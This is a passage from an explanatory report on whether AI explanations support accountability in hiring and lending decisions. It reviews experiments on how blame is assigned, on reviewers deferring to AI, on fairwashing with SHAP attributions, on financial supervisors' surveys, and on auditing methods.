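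A letter that cites the rejected applicant's three-year employment gap, for example, sounds much like the one about experience, although the gap may be a proxy for her sex. Readers would probably miss that connection, as people in Goyal and colleagues' lending study missed the one between women's colleges and sex, and the letter would then do little to change whom they blame.

### Whether people blame the right actor

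Participants blamed the developer mainly according to how unfair the decision was, and the user mainly according to how much harm it did. Lima and colleagues suggest that this is because the developer controls how the system works, while the user controls where it is used and therefore what happens if it fails. Dividing blame this way is sensible, but it could work against the applicant. Participants rated the harm from Taylor's rejection at 3.9 out of 6, only a little above the middle of the scale, so an employer may be blamed less for a wrongful rejection than a hospital is for a death.

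It is also reasonable that the sexist explanation made people blame the developer rather than the software. This is more useful for accountability, because the developer can change the system and pay compensation, while the software can do neither. Lima and colleagues, however, worry that people underreact to discrimination by machines, and cite research in which participants felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did.

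Some philosophers and lawyers fear that AI will become a "responsibility shield" that absorbs the blame its makers deserve. Lima and colleagues found no sign of this among their participants, although many did blame the AI. They classified written comments from 993 people. Of these, 417 cited the AI's own part in the decision as a reason to blame it. They blamed the AI much more than the other participants did, but they also blamed the developer slightly more. Another 174 rejected the idea of blaming software and gave the AI almost no blame. These attitudes explained far more of the variation in how much people blamed the AI than anything the researchers changed in the stories.

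The excuse behind Matthias's responsibility gap, that the machine learned the behaviour by itself, was not very effective either. In the third experiment, some participants read that the system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This hardly changed how much control they thought the developer had, and it had no clear effect on blame. A vendor would probably not persuade the public that it was innocent by telling the applicant that no programmer had written a rule about employment gaps. Matthias might reply that the public is being unfair to the vendor, and an opinion survey cannot settle whether it is.

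These experiments can't show whether explanations lead people to blame the right actor, because participants weren't told who was at fault. They didn't learn, for example, whether the developer had used bad data or the company had ignored a warning. The stories also had no human reviewer, so the experiments don't show whether people would make the HR manager a scapegoat.

Researchers could test this by writing stories with a known culprit. In one version, the vendor has hidden the problem with employment gaps from the employer. In the other, the vendor has warned the employer not to score people with career breaks, and the employer has ignored the warning. Half of the participants in each version also see the explanation "employment gap: minus 22 points". The average ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

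| Who was at fault | Explanation | Blame of the vendor | Blame of the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | No | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Vendor | Yes | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Employer | No | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Employer | Yes | 4.8 | 3.4 |

The full table shows that the explanation shifts blame to the vendor whoever is at fault. This is to be expected, because the sentence about the 22 points is the same in both versions and contains no information about the warning. Someone who ran only the version with the guilty vendor would wrongly conclude that explanations help people find the culprit. To help people choose between the vendor and the employer, an explanation would have to include what each of them knew and did.

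### Reviewers who assign responsibility to the AI

People judge Taylor's story as onlookers, but the HR manager has to judge her own part in the decision. She may check less carefully if she thinks the software is responsible for the result.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations encourage this attitude. For each of twelve cars, 200 participants judged whether the market value was above or below $15,000, saw an AI system's recommendation and then gave a final answer. A randomly chosen 102 of them also saw feature attributions for the recommendation. The system was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with its data so that it was right only half the time. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

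Over the twelve tasks, participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice about once on average, and corrected a wrong answer by following right advice only 0.6 times. In a survey after the tasks, they reported how transparent and competent they had found the AI, and how far they thought it was responsible for the outcome.

Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which perceived transparency can affect the adoption of wrong advice in several ways. Each link has a coefficient, *b*, which measures its strength when the other factors in the model are held constant. A minus sign means that when one thing goes up, the other tends to go down. For a route with two links, the coefficients are multiplied:

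| Route from perceived transparency to adopting wrong advice | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | 0.217 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | 0.211 |
| Total | | 0.173 |

Among people with the same level of trust in the system and the same view of who was responsible, those who found the system more transparent adopted less wrong advice, as supporters of explanations would hope. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and assign it more responsibility, and both were associated with adopting more wrong advice. These associations outweighed the first, so overall, people who found the system more transparent adopted more wrong advice.

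The experiment doesn't establish that explanations make reviewers careless by making them feel less responsible. It randomised only whether participants saw explanations, not how transparent they found the system or how much responsibility they assigned to it. The coefficients involving those two factors are correlations, which could have other causes. For example, someone who likes technology may find the system clear, think it competent and follow its advice, without any of these causing the others.

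Another problem is that participants answered the questions about responsibility after making their decisions. Someone who had followed the AI's advice several times could truthfully say that the advice had largely determined the outcome, so following it may have caused the judgement of responsibility rather than the other way round.

The randomised evidence is much weaker than it appears from the model. Explanations made the system seem only modestly more transparent (*b* = 0.192). Seeing explanations had a simple correlation of 0.10 with assigning responsibility to the AI, and of 0.10 with adopting wrong advice. In a sample of 200, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance. The shift in responsibility is a plausible reason why explanations sometimes make reviewers worse at catching errors, but testing it requires an experiment that directly changes people's sense of responsibility,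 for example by telling one group that they will have to answer for their decisions and another that the software's owner will.

All of this concerns perceived responsibility. If the HR manager holds the software responsible for the applicant's rejection, she does not transfer any legal duty to it. Her employer can still discipline her, and the applicant can still sue her employer.

### Choosing an adviser who can take the blame

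Managers may also think about blame before they decide. Researchers can ask them about this using invented scenarios. Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga (2024) did so in *It was(n't) me*, which reports vignette experiments on how managers attribute responsibility when AI advises them. Researchers can also give managers a decision to make and watch how they use the advice.

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, asked experienced managers to forecast sales, with payments that depended on the experiment. The managers received advice from either a human marketing expert or an AI system, and the adviser was either "blamable" or not. In the authors' theory, an adviser is blamable if the manager's superiors think highly of that adviser. A manager who followed a respected expert can blame the expert when the forecast turns out badly, but one who followed a trainee is unlikely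 to have that excuse accepted.

Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers used advice partly to share responsibility when they had an adviser they could blame, and concentrated on accuracy when they didn't. The managers preferred to share responsibility with a human rather than an AI system, unless they found the AI socially competent, which the researchers measured by how easy managers found it to interact with. It is hard to tell whether a manager wants to share responsibility or to be accurate, though, because she might reasonably expect a respected adviser to be right. The finding about social competence is based on the managers' own perceptions, so it has the same weakness as the later links in the car-price model.

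If the finding holds, better explanations could make it easier for managers to blame software for a wrong decision. Aschauer and colleagues argue that a socially competent adviser makes a better scapegoat because it can help justify the decision to the manager's boss. If an applicant complained, an HR manager could defend her decision to her boss more easily with a fluent paragraph about the applicant's weaknesses than with only the number 41, whether or not she had checked the paragraph. The experiment did not vary explanations, so this is only a possibility, but employers are increasingly buying software that can write such paragraphs.

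If a boss accepts this defence, perceived responsibility turns into something close to an accountability gap, because the manager has an excuse and the software cannot face consequences. But the boss may reply that the manager had the authority to reject the advice. The manager then has enforceable responsibility, even if she would like to share it.

### Avoiding explanations that would reveal unfairness

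An explanation might make others hold a manager more responsible, because she can no longer claim that she didn't know about the problem. She could avoid this by not looking at the explanation.

In Chan's loan experiment, participants whose pay depended on loan repayment tended to avoid explanations that might reveal discrimination. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

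In a version of the experiment that drew attention to checking the system for fairness, participants who earned more if the loans were repaid were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those whose pay did not depend on repayment. This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic information with arbitrary details.

The 10-point difference is small compared with the roughly 55% of people who skipped explanations overall. Many probably skipped them because they were not interested or thought the prediction was all they needed. An employer might therefore reduce deliberate avoidance by changing how it pays its recruiters, but most explanations might still go unread.

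A second experiment, whose facts resemble the hiring case, had no conflict between profit and fairness. The AI had labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate, which is not a sign of risk. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants would now know to distrust the label if the gap was the reason for it. But they offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before. They offered 23.7% more only after someone had guided them through this reasoning.

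An HR manager could make the same mistake. After learning the reason for the applicant's gap from the covering letter, the manager might think there is no longer any need to read why the software gave a low score.

Leaving an explanation unopened shouldn't morally excuse a manager. Baum and colleagues' condition for direct responsibility is that a person knew, *or could have known*, what she was doing, and this manager could have known. On this view, making an explanation available can close Matthias's responsibility gap even if nobody reads it, but only in the moral sense. To enforce the responsibility, somebody must be able to find out that the explanation was available, that the manager had time to read it and that she didn't. The employer has the records that would show this, but it might also prefer not to look, since a manager who didn't know about discrimination may be more convenient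 for it than one who knew and approved the rejection anyway.

### Calling AI an employee

The words companies use for software can also change how responsible people feel. Some companies now give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (July 2026), Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group tested how this affects the managers who check the agents' work.

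*Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written by Krass for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a study of 1,261 HR and finance managers in the US, Canada or the EU. About 31% said they already described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or work charts.

Participants had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. Everyone received the same documents, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool for one group, an AI employee called Alex-3 for another, and a human employee called Alex for a third. The experiment produced 813 usable responses.

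Overall, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. But among managers whose organisations already had AI on the chart, those who thought they were checking Alex-3's work checked it less well than those who thought they were checking a tool's output. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes this as a fall of about 16% in error detection, and Krass as a 16% fall in monitoring intensity. These managers also assigned more accountability to the AI and less to themselves, and were more likely to ask for someone else to review the work.

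The overall result and this subgroup's result are compatible, because a 16% fall among 23% of managers would lower the average by only about 4%, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. But if the subgroup made up 23% of the 813 responses, it contained only about 190 people, or just over 60 for each of the three descriptions. Results from so few people can change a lot when someone repeats the experiment, and researchers who look at several subgroups are likely to find a difference in one of them by chance.

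It is also uncertain whether the organisation chart caused the problem. Within the subgroup, the researchers randomly assigned whether the author was described as Alex-3 or as a tool, so that comparison is fair. But they did not randomly assign which companies put AI on their charts. Companies that do so may be keener on AI in general, or may already have trained their managers to delegate more to it, so a company that copied only the chart might not see the same effect.

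Managers scrutinised the human Alex's work most closely, so calling the author an employee doesn't by itself make people careless. Wiles told HCAMag that managers may stop seeing themselves as using a tool and start seeing themselves as delegating to an employee. They also tend to assume that their company would not have given them a bad AI employee. One manager the researchers interviewed said that when something went wrong, people asked why Kevin, an AI agent, had made a mistake.

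The requests for another review may reflect caution, but they can also be a way to pass on the work. In one comparison that Krass reports, 98% of a control group asked for an extra review when it was free, and only 45% when it was costly. If each manager assumes that the next person will check properly, two people can sign every file without either of them reading it carefully.

Someone who blames Kevin or Alex-3 is giving an opinion about responsibility that the company's lawyers would probably not share. That opinion could still create an accountability gap inside the company. A boss who asks why Kevin made a mistake may send the question to the technical team and never ask the manager why she approved Kevin's work.

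### Expecting to justify a decision

If reviewers check less when they feel less responsible, an employer could try to make them feel more responsible by telling them they will have to justify their decisions. Psychologists have already done a good deal of research on this. Matschak and colleagues draw on a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who argued that people examine evidence more carefully and systematically when they expect to be held responsible for their judgements, because they want to have a defence ready. This may also make them less prone to some common biases.

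The HR manager would have to know before she decides that her boss may ask how she dealt with the applicant's career break. She would then have a reason to open the file and look for it. If the question comes as a surprise six months later, it can no longer improve that decision, and she may just invent a respectable reason for what she did.

But a manager who expects to be questioned may choose the option that is easiest to defend instead of checking more carefully. Aschauer and colleagues cite a study in which forecasters who had to explain every adjustment in writing made fewer and smaller adjustments. This can improve forecasts, because people often adjust them out of optimism or in response to random changes. In hiring, the same rule could discourage managers from objecting to wrong scores. Aschauer and colleagues also cite a study which found that people who expected to justify their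 travel arrangements preferred to let an automated agent make them.

The same paper also reports that forecasters feel more responsible for a forecast when they have changed it a lot. A manager who follows the software's recommendation may therefore feel less responsible, although approving a rejection affects the applicant just as much as making one. Many employers probably reinforce this without meaning to. If the software requires a written reason to override a score but only a click to approve it, disagreeing takes more work and leaves a record with the manager's name on it.

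An employer could remove this imbalance by asking for reasons in both cases. Matschak and colleagues suggest making users justify a change of mind when they accept the AI's explanation. Writing a reason in every case would take too much time, and managers would soon start to copy and paste. It would be quicker to select some decisions at random and ask the manager about them.

Suppose the employer rejects 2,000 applicants a year and reviews 5% of these decisions for ten minutes each, which makes 100 reviews and about 17 hours of work. The manager would not know in advance which decisions would be reviewed, so she would have a reason to take care with all of them. The reviewer should ask what she checked and what would have changed her mind. If the reviewer asks only whether she followed the software, the manager will learn that following it is the safe choice. The experiments on AI and responsibility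 described above do not test this arrangement, but an employer could try it on half of its managers and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

The reviewer's own interests matter too. A boss who bought the software and wants to show that it saves time may be happy with a manager who approves everything. The manager would be fully accountable, since her boss can question her, judge her and affect her career, but this would not help the applicant unless her boss cared about wrongful rejections as well as speed.

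### Giving responsibility to someone who can use it

Wiles recommends that each AI agent have a human owner who is responsible if it does something wrong. This would at least give people inside the company somebody to ask. The experiment did not test whether managers check more carefully when an agent has a named owner. Managers who are not the owner might check less if they decide that errors are the owner's problem.

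Matschak and colleagues propose displaying a message such as "Final decision authority remains with you." This may make the manager feel more responsible, but the employer also has to make it true. If she has two minutes per file, cannot see how the software reached the score and gets into trouble for approving too few rejections, the message mostly protects the employer, because it makes her easier to blame without helping her prevent the error. The AI Act's postponed rules on oversight are better as written, because they also cover the overseer's training and authority.

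The law can hold more than one party liable for a wrong decision. Lima and colleagues found that people blamed both developers and users heavily, and suggest joint and several liability as a possible starting point for policy. Under such a rule, an injured person can usually claim the full amount from any liable party, and the liable parties then divide the cost among themselves. The applicant would not have to work out from a letter about her employment gap whether the vendor or the employer had made the mistake. She would still have to prove that the rejection was unlawful, but the two companies, which have the contracts, test results and records, would have to argue over which of them was at fault.

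## Checking explanations from outside: regulators and auditors

The companies that hold most of the evidence about the applicant's rejection also write the explanations of it.

An employer has little to gain by misleading its own HR manager, since it usually wants her to hire good people, but it may gain a lot by misleading a regulator that could fine it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first kind of situation cooperative and the second adversarial. Lying to a regulator is risky, because a whistleblower or a court order might expose the lie. But the employer may not need to lie, because the usual methods often let it choose between several correct explanations.

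### How a Shapley attribution works

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes SHAP as the most widely used method for explaining machine learning predictions. SHAP is a feature attribution method based on Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's result and the result for a reference case.

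The calculation starts from the reference case and replaces its inputs with the applicant's, one at a time. It credits each input with the resulting change in the output. Since the credit can depend on the order of replacement, the method averages each input's credit over all possible orders.

Suppose part of the hiring software deducts points according to this rule:

*f* = 10 × *x*₁ × *x*₂

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the applicant has a long gap in her employment and 0 if she doesn't, and *x*₂ is 1 if she lacks a recent training certificate and 0 if she has one. The software therefore deducts 10 points only from people who have a long gap and no recent certificate. The rejected applicant has both problems, so she loses 10 points. The table divides those points between the two inputs, using two different reference cases.

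| Reference case | Order of replacement | Points due to the gap | Points due to the missing certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, has certificate (0,0) | Gap first | 0 | 10 |
| | Certificate first | 10 | 0 |
| | **Average** | **5** | **5** |
| Gap, has certificate (1,0) | Gap first | 0 | 10 |
| | Certificate first | 0 | 10 |
| | **Average** | **0** | **10** |

The applicant lost five points for her gap and five for her missing certificate when compared with someone who has a certificate and no gap. If she is instead compared with someone who has a certificate and a gap, she lost all ten points for the missing certificate and none for the gap. Both calculations are correct, and they use the same model, decision and method.

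The two attributions are based on slightly different questions, but an employer writing to the applicant is unlikely to say which one it used. An employer worried about a discrimination claim would prefer the attribution in which the gap does not count against her. It could defend that choice by saying it had compared her with other people returning to work, which sounds considerate.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula for the credit that input *j* receives:

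φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*. Here *n* is the number of inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* are known to have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. In practice, companies usually compare a person with a whole dataset, such as last year's applicants, and average the results, so they have to decide whom to include in the dataset.

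### Choosing among correct explanations

Bordt and colleagues found the same ambiguity in standard datasets. They applied four explanation methods to one prediction about a person's income. SHAP gave a large role to the first of 12 inputs, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, gave the largest role to the ninth. In a German dataset on credit risk, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. A bank could therefore give a rejected customer whichever explanation was least likely to cause trouble.

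Companies also influence explanations when they choose a model. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same type of model trained on random labels. A regulator who saw only these explanations could hardly tell whether the model had learned anything.

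Bordt and colleagues argue from this that post-hoc explanations defeat the law's purpose when interests conflict. Only a true explanation can help people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. But a complicated model usually has no single true reason for an output, so if the employer picks a convenient explanation, a judge has no correct one to compare it with. The explanation may also do harm by making the decision look objective. Bordt and colleagues still consider these methods useful where everyone shares a goal, for example when developers look for errors in their own model.

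Even with this ambiguity, the company can't give any explanation it likes. In the example above, no choice of reference would let it blame the applicant's typing speed, because the rule doesn't use it. A regulator could also prescribe the method and the reference group, or ask for results against several groups. Bordt and colleagues reply that no choice is objectively better than another, and that the company would still control the design of the model. But a somewhat arbitrary rule can still be useful. The four-fifths threshold in hiring is also arbitrary, but it at least prevents each employer from choosing its own.

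### How much room there is for fairwashing

Fairwashing is the deliberate version of this problem. A company searches for an explanation that makes its unfair model look fair while still matching most of the model's decisions, so that nobody notices.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how well this can work. They trained four types of complex model on each of four datasets, then looked for simple models that could pass as explanations of the complex ones. They kept only explanations that were at most half as unfair as the complex model, according to four statistical measures of fairness. An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the complex model.

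| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap between the groups in the original models | Fidelity of the fairer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in the US | Women and men | 16–17 points | Over 92% |
| Marketing by a Portuguese bank | People aged 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | Over 96% |
| Reoffending in Florida | Black and White defendants | 24–28 points | Over 81% |
| Credit card default in Taiwan | Women and men | 2–3 points | Over 90% |

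The gap in the table is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, such as predictions of a high income or a new offence. The Taiwanese result is less alarming than it looks, because the models were nearly fair to begin with. The income result is more worrying, because a company could halve the apparent gap between women and men with an explanation that was wrong about fewer than one person in twelve.

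A mismatch of a few percent between an explanation and the model would not prove to a regulator that the company had manipulated the explanation, because honest simple explanations had only slightly higher fidelity than the manipulated ones. The manipulated explanations also worked about as well for people whose data had played no part in creating them, and for other models trained on the same task. Comparing old explanations with an updated model would therefore probably not reveal the manipulation either.

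Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating how fair and how unfair an explanation could look while still closely matching the model. If the range is wide, an explanation that looks fair is weak evidence that the model is fair. Their experiments measure how easy fairwashing is, but not how many companies do it.

### What an explanation cannot prove

Honest explanations have limits too, and researchers proved several of them in 2026. One limit concerns explanations that rank a model's inputs by importance. Two inputs often carry nearly the same information, such as the length of an employment gap and the number of months worked in the past five years. A model can learn to rely on either, and random details of training may determine which. In a proof checked by computer, Caraker and colleagues showed that in such cases no ranking can at once be faithful to the model, remain stable when the developer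 retrains it, and rank every input.

They also found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In lending, for example, income may rank as the main factor in about half of the retrained models, and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. The main reason given in a refusal letter would then depend on chance. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduces such reversals to below 1%, but closely related inputs then come out as tied.

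This is a serious problem for an auditor who uses SHAP to check whether a model relies on a proxy for sex. Retraining could move the employment gap from the top of the ranking to below a harmless input that carries the same information. But the theorem is about differences between retrained versions, and the applicant's rejection came from one particular version. A ranking can describe that version accurately even if it doesn't describe the next one well.

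Shapley values may also be more useful for comparing groups than for ranking inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests whether a model's attributions depend on a protected characteristic, and derives guarantees for fairness audits from the mathematical properties of Shapley values. The auditor needs the attributions for many people for this test, so a single applicant's letter would not be enough.

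Popoola and Sheppard argue more broadly that, for any method that examines only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair one that the method cannot tell apart. In their sketch of a proof, the unfair model behaves fairly on the cases the auditor tests and unfairly on real people. They call this a permanent barrier, but the sketch depends on test cases that differ from real ones. Some explanation methods do test a model on combinations of inputs that no real person has. A company would find it harder to prepare for an auditor who tested the model on real applications.

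#### Whether this particular decision was wrong

A rejected applicant cares more about her own rejection than about the model in general. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations can reveal a mistake in some case similar to hers, but not that the decision about her was wrong.

The letter states that she would have scored 63 without the gap. Suppose this is accurate, and she correctly believes that the gap has no bearing on how well she would do the job. She and an otherwise identical applicant without a gap should then receive the same decision, so the software has made a mistake about one of them. But this doesn't show whether it should have accepted both applicants or rejected both.

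Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can settle it or at least help more. One is wrong data, for instance if the software recorded a three-month gap as three years and correcting it would lift her above 60. Another is relevant information that the software ignored, such as proof that she did similar work unpaid during the gap.

The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. A vendor could usually have trained many models with about the same accuracy, and it picked one of them partly by chance. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 60 would reject the applicant while 40 would accept her. Either 60 of the models are wrong about her or 40 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. The employer could hardly claim that the data required its decision. This calculation assumes that her data is correct and that the vendor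 had no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

Applicants can't train 100 models themselves, but a regulator could order the vendor to do it. Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the GDPR already gives individuals some rights to these kinds of evidence.

They judge whether a decision is wrong by the employer's own aim of hiring people who will do the job well. Discrimination law applies a different standard, so the counterfactual about the gap can still be valuable evidence in court if someone recognises what it means. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* cites Grote and Paulo's argument that ordinary people may lack the statistical skill and knowledge of the field needed to interpret explanations correctly. Regulators can at least hire people with that expertise.

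### Accurate details that distract

An explanation can also mislead by including too much. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) reports an experiment that tested this. "Trust junk" is information that makes people trust a model without helping them judge it.

The researchers built a deliberately discriminatory model to predict who would pass the American bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

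Eighty-three online participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and basic information about where the model came from. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other characteristics, and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but it did not reveal that the model used only race and gender.

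Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. A larger share of their mistakes came from following the model. They also reported more trust in it than participants who saw only the basics. On a scale from 1 to 7, the groups that saw more information rated the model's fairness towards different races at 4.8, compared with 3.9 for the group that saw the least. The groups' ratings of its fairness between men and women did not differ significantly.

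In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. Nobody in any group correctly worked out how the model made its predictions. A few extra charts seem to have made people less suspicious, perhaps because they assumed the model used all the information on the screen.

The experiment was small, and Correll and colleagues chose accurate details that would mislead as much as possible. No group saw an honest statement of what the model used, so the experiment doesn't show that longer explanations are always worse. A professional investigator would probably be harder to distract than someone paid to complete an online survey. But a company under investigation can spend more time preparing its charts than these researchers had reason to, and it can hand over hundreds of pages of them.

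### What financial supervisors and banks report

These studies are proofs, experiments on standard datasets and one survey of crowdworkers. None tested whether an explanation helped a regulator find a fault in a real company's system. Studies involving regulators are rare, and the main ones come from finance, where supervisors have inspected banks' statistical models for decades.

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, took part in the 2021 study *Perspectives on Explainable AI in The Financial Sector*. Researchers interviewed staff at three large banks and two supervisors, DNB and the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM). The interviews covered consumer credit, money laundering and the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Interviewees considered ten types of explanation, ranging from the reasons for a particular outcome to the names of the people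 accountable for the system.

The supervisors wanted all ten types in every case. The banks thought only some were relevant to a supervisor, and suggested that asking for all of them could amount to micromanagement. For the capital model, for example, the bank's list left out the model's accuracy and the reasons for individual outcomes. The disagreement was partly about terminology, because banks regarded some of the requests as ordinary supervision rather than explanations of AI.

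The banks also wanted supervisors to understand that explanation methods generally reveal only correlations and cannot make every model fully explainable. The central bank had not defined what counted as a sufficient explanation. One bank was reluctant to use more advanced AI for its capital model because approval took so long. Explanation requirements had therefore influenced its choice of model before anyone had to explain a decision, though this effect could lead banks to avoid good models as well as bad ones.

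The interviews covered too few institutions to show what supervisors in general want. They also recorded expectations rather than results. Nobody checked whether a supervisor with all ten types of explanation would notice more problems than one with five.

Banks may not understand their AI systems well enough to explain them to anyone. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regularly survey British financial firms about this. Their 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. NeoXam's *Financial Services Firms Rush to AI Despite Lack of Understanding*, a reprint of a trade press article, reports that 46% of firms said they had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% a complete one.

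The latest edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was completed in full by about 100 firms. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), only 24% of firms said they understood these suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

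These figures don't show that understanding has declined since 2024, because the later question covered only suppliers' systems. Firms also reported their own understanding, and the true level may be lower because they have little reason to admit to their regulator that they don't understand the AI they use. If the regulator asks for an explanation, a bank that relies on its supplier's assurances can only repeat them, and they may never have been checked.

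*Managing explanations*, a paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, examined the rules that supervisors apply. It found that only a few national authorities had specific guidelines on how financial firms should manage their models. It reviewed six documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the US. Most don't mention explainability but imply a need for it, for example by requiring independent staff to check whether a model is conceptually sound. Firms would find it hard to meet such requirements with complex AI models, and even harder with models from outside suppliers.

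Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors accept less explainability in return for better performance if the bank has adequate safeguards. A complex model may predict losses better than a simple one, which also protects the bank's customers. When a bank uses AI to calculate its capital requirement, the supervisor could limit the model to certain types of risk. Or it could set a minimum requirement that applies whatever the model's output, which would limit the damage from a bad model even if nobody found out why it was bad.

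A minimum impact ratio could limit the damage from hiring software in the same way, but rejected applicants would still need a way to challenge mistakes in their own cases.

### Explanations designed for the regulator's question

Most explanation tools try to summarise which factors most affect a model's output overall. A regulator usually has a narrower concern, such as discrimination against women. If only one applicant in twenty has a long employment gap, such gaps will hardly feature in a summary of the average score, although they may account for much of the difference between men's and women's scores.

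Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, tested explanations aimed at a specific concern. They start from a theoretical model in which a lender wants accurate predictions, while a regulator also cares about something else but can see only a simple description of the lender's system. The regulator allows any system whose description meets its conditions.

They then simulated this with real American credit data. The lender's system was trained on more than 200,000 borrowers, with over 500 pieces of information about each. One simulated regulator's goal was to reduce the difference in approval rates between minority and other applicants. The researchers tested several policies and measured the results on data not used to train the system.

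| Policy | Advantage of non-minority applicants in approval rates |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Only a simple, fully transparent model allowed | 3.5 percentage points |
| Complex model with a general explanation | 0.9 percentage points |
| Complex model with an explanation targeted at group differences | Close to zero |

The simple model was considerably worse at predicting defaults than the complex ones and did little to reduce the difference between groups. So full transparency was worse here for both the lender and the regulator. The targeted explanation worked best because it described the system using the variables most closely related to group differences. In the hiring case, a regulator could similarly ask about employment gaps, part-time work and career breaks, instead of accepting the vendor's list of the ten most important inputs.

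These are the most encouraging numbers for explanations in this area, but they come from a simulation in which the description is always accurate. A real lender could try to design a system that looks fair in the description but is unfair in ways the description doesn't cover. The regulator also has to know which problems to look for, because an explanation targeted at race might miss discrimination against disabled people. Blattner and colleagues do show that a partial explanation can be useful if the regulator chooses what it covers and can reject the system based on what it reveals.

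#### Fewer questions for an auditor

Explanations might also save auditors work. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor checking whether a model is sensitive to a particular input, such as the employment gap. The auditor can't see the model but can send the company made-up applications and receive the decisions.

Without explanations, the auditor can send pairs of applications that differ only in the gap and look for a pair with different outcomes. If the gap changes the outcome in one pair out of 100, the auditor needs about 300 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair.

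One application can be enough to check whether the model uses the gap, if the company provides the right counterfactual explanation. This works for linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose the company has to return the closest possible application that would have had a different outcome. Each input in that application differs from the original in proportion to its weight, so the gap changes if and only if the model uses it.

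Other explanations helped less. In the worst case, an anchor (a rule describing a range of similar cases with the same outcome) may add nothing, although in experiments typical anchors reduced the number of questions the auditor had to ask. To audit a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of yes-or-no questions, the auditor may have to explore the whole tree.

The result holds only if the company answers truthfully, the model is linear, and the explanation is the closest counterfactual. Modern hiring software often isn't linear. The letter stating that the applicant would have scored 63 without the gap changes only one input, so an auditor could not use it to learn about the others. Yadav and colleagues measure only whether the model uses an input, so the auditor would still have to find out whether that use disadvantages women.

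### Testing the system directly

Bordt and colleagues point out that a regulator needs access to the system even to check whether an explanation is related to the system at all. They argue that a regulator with that access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions.

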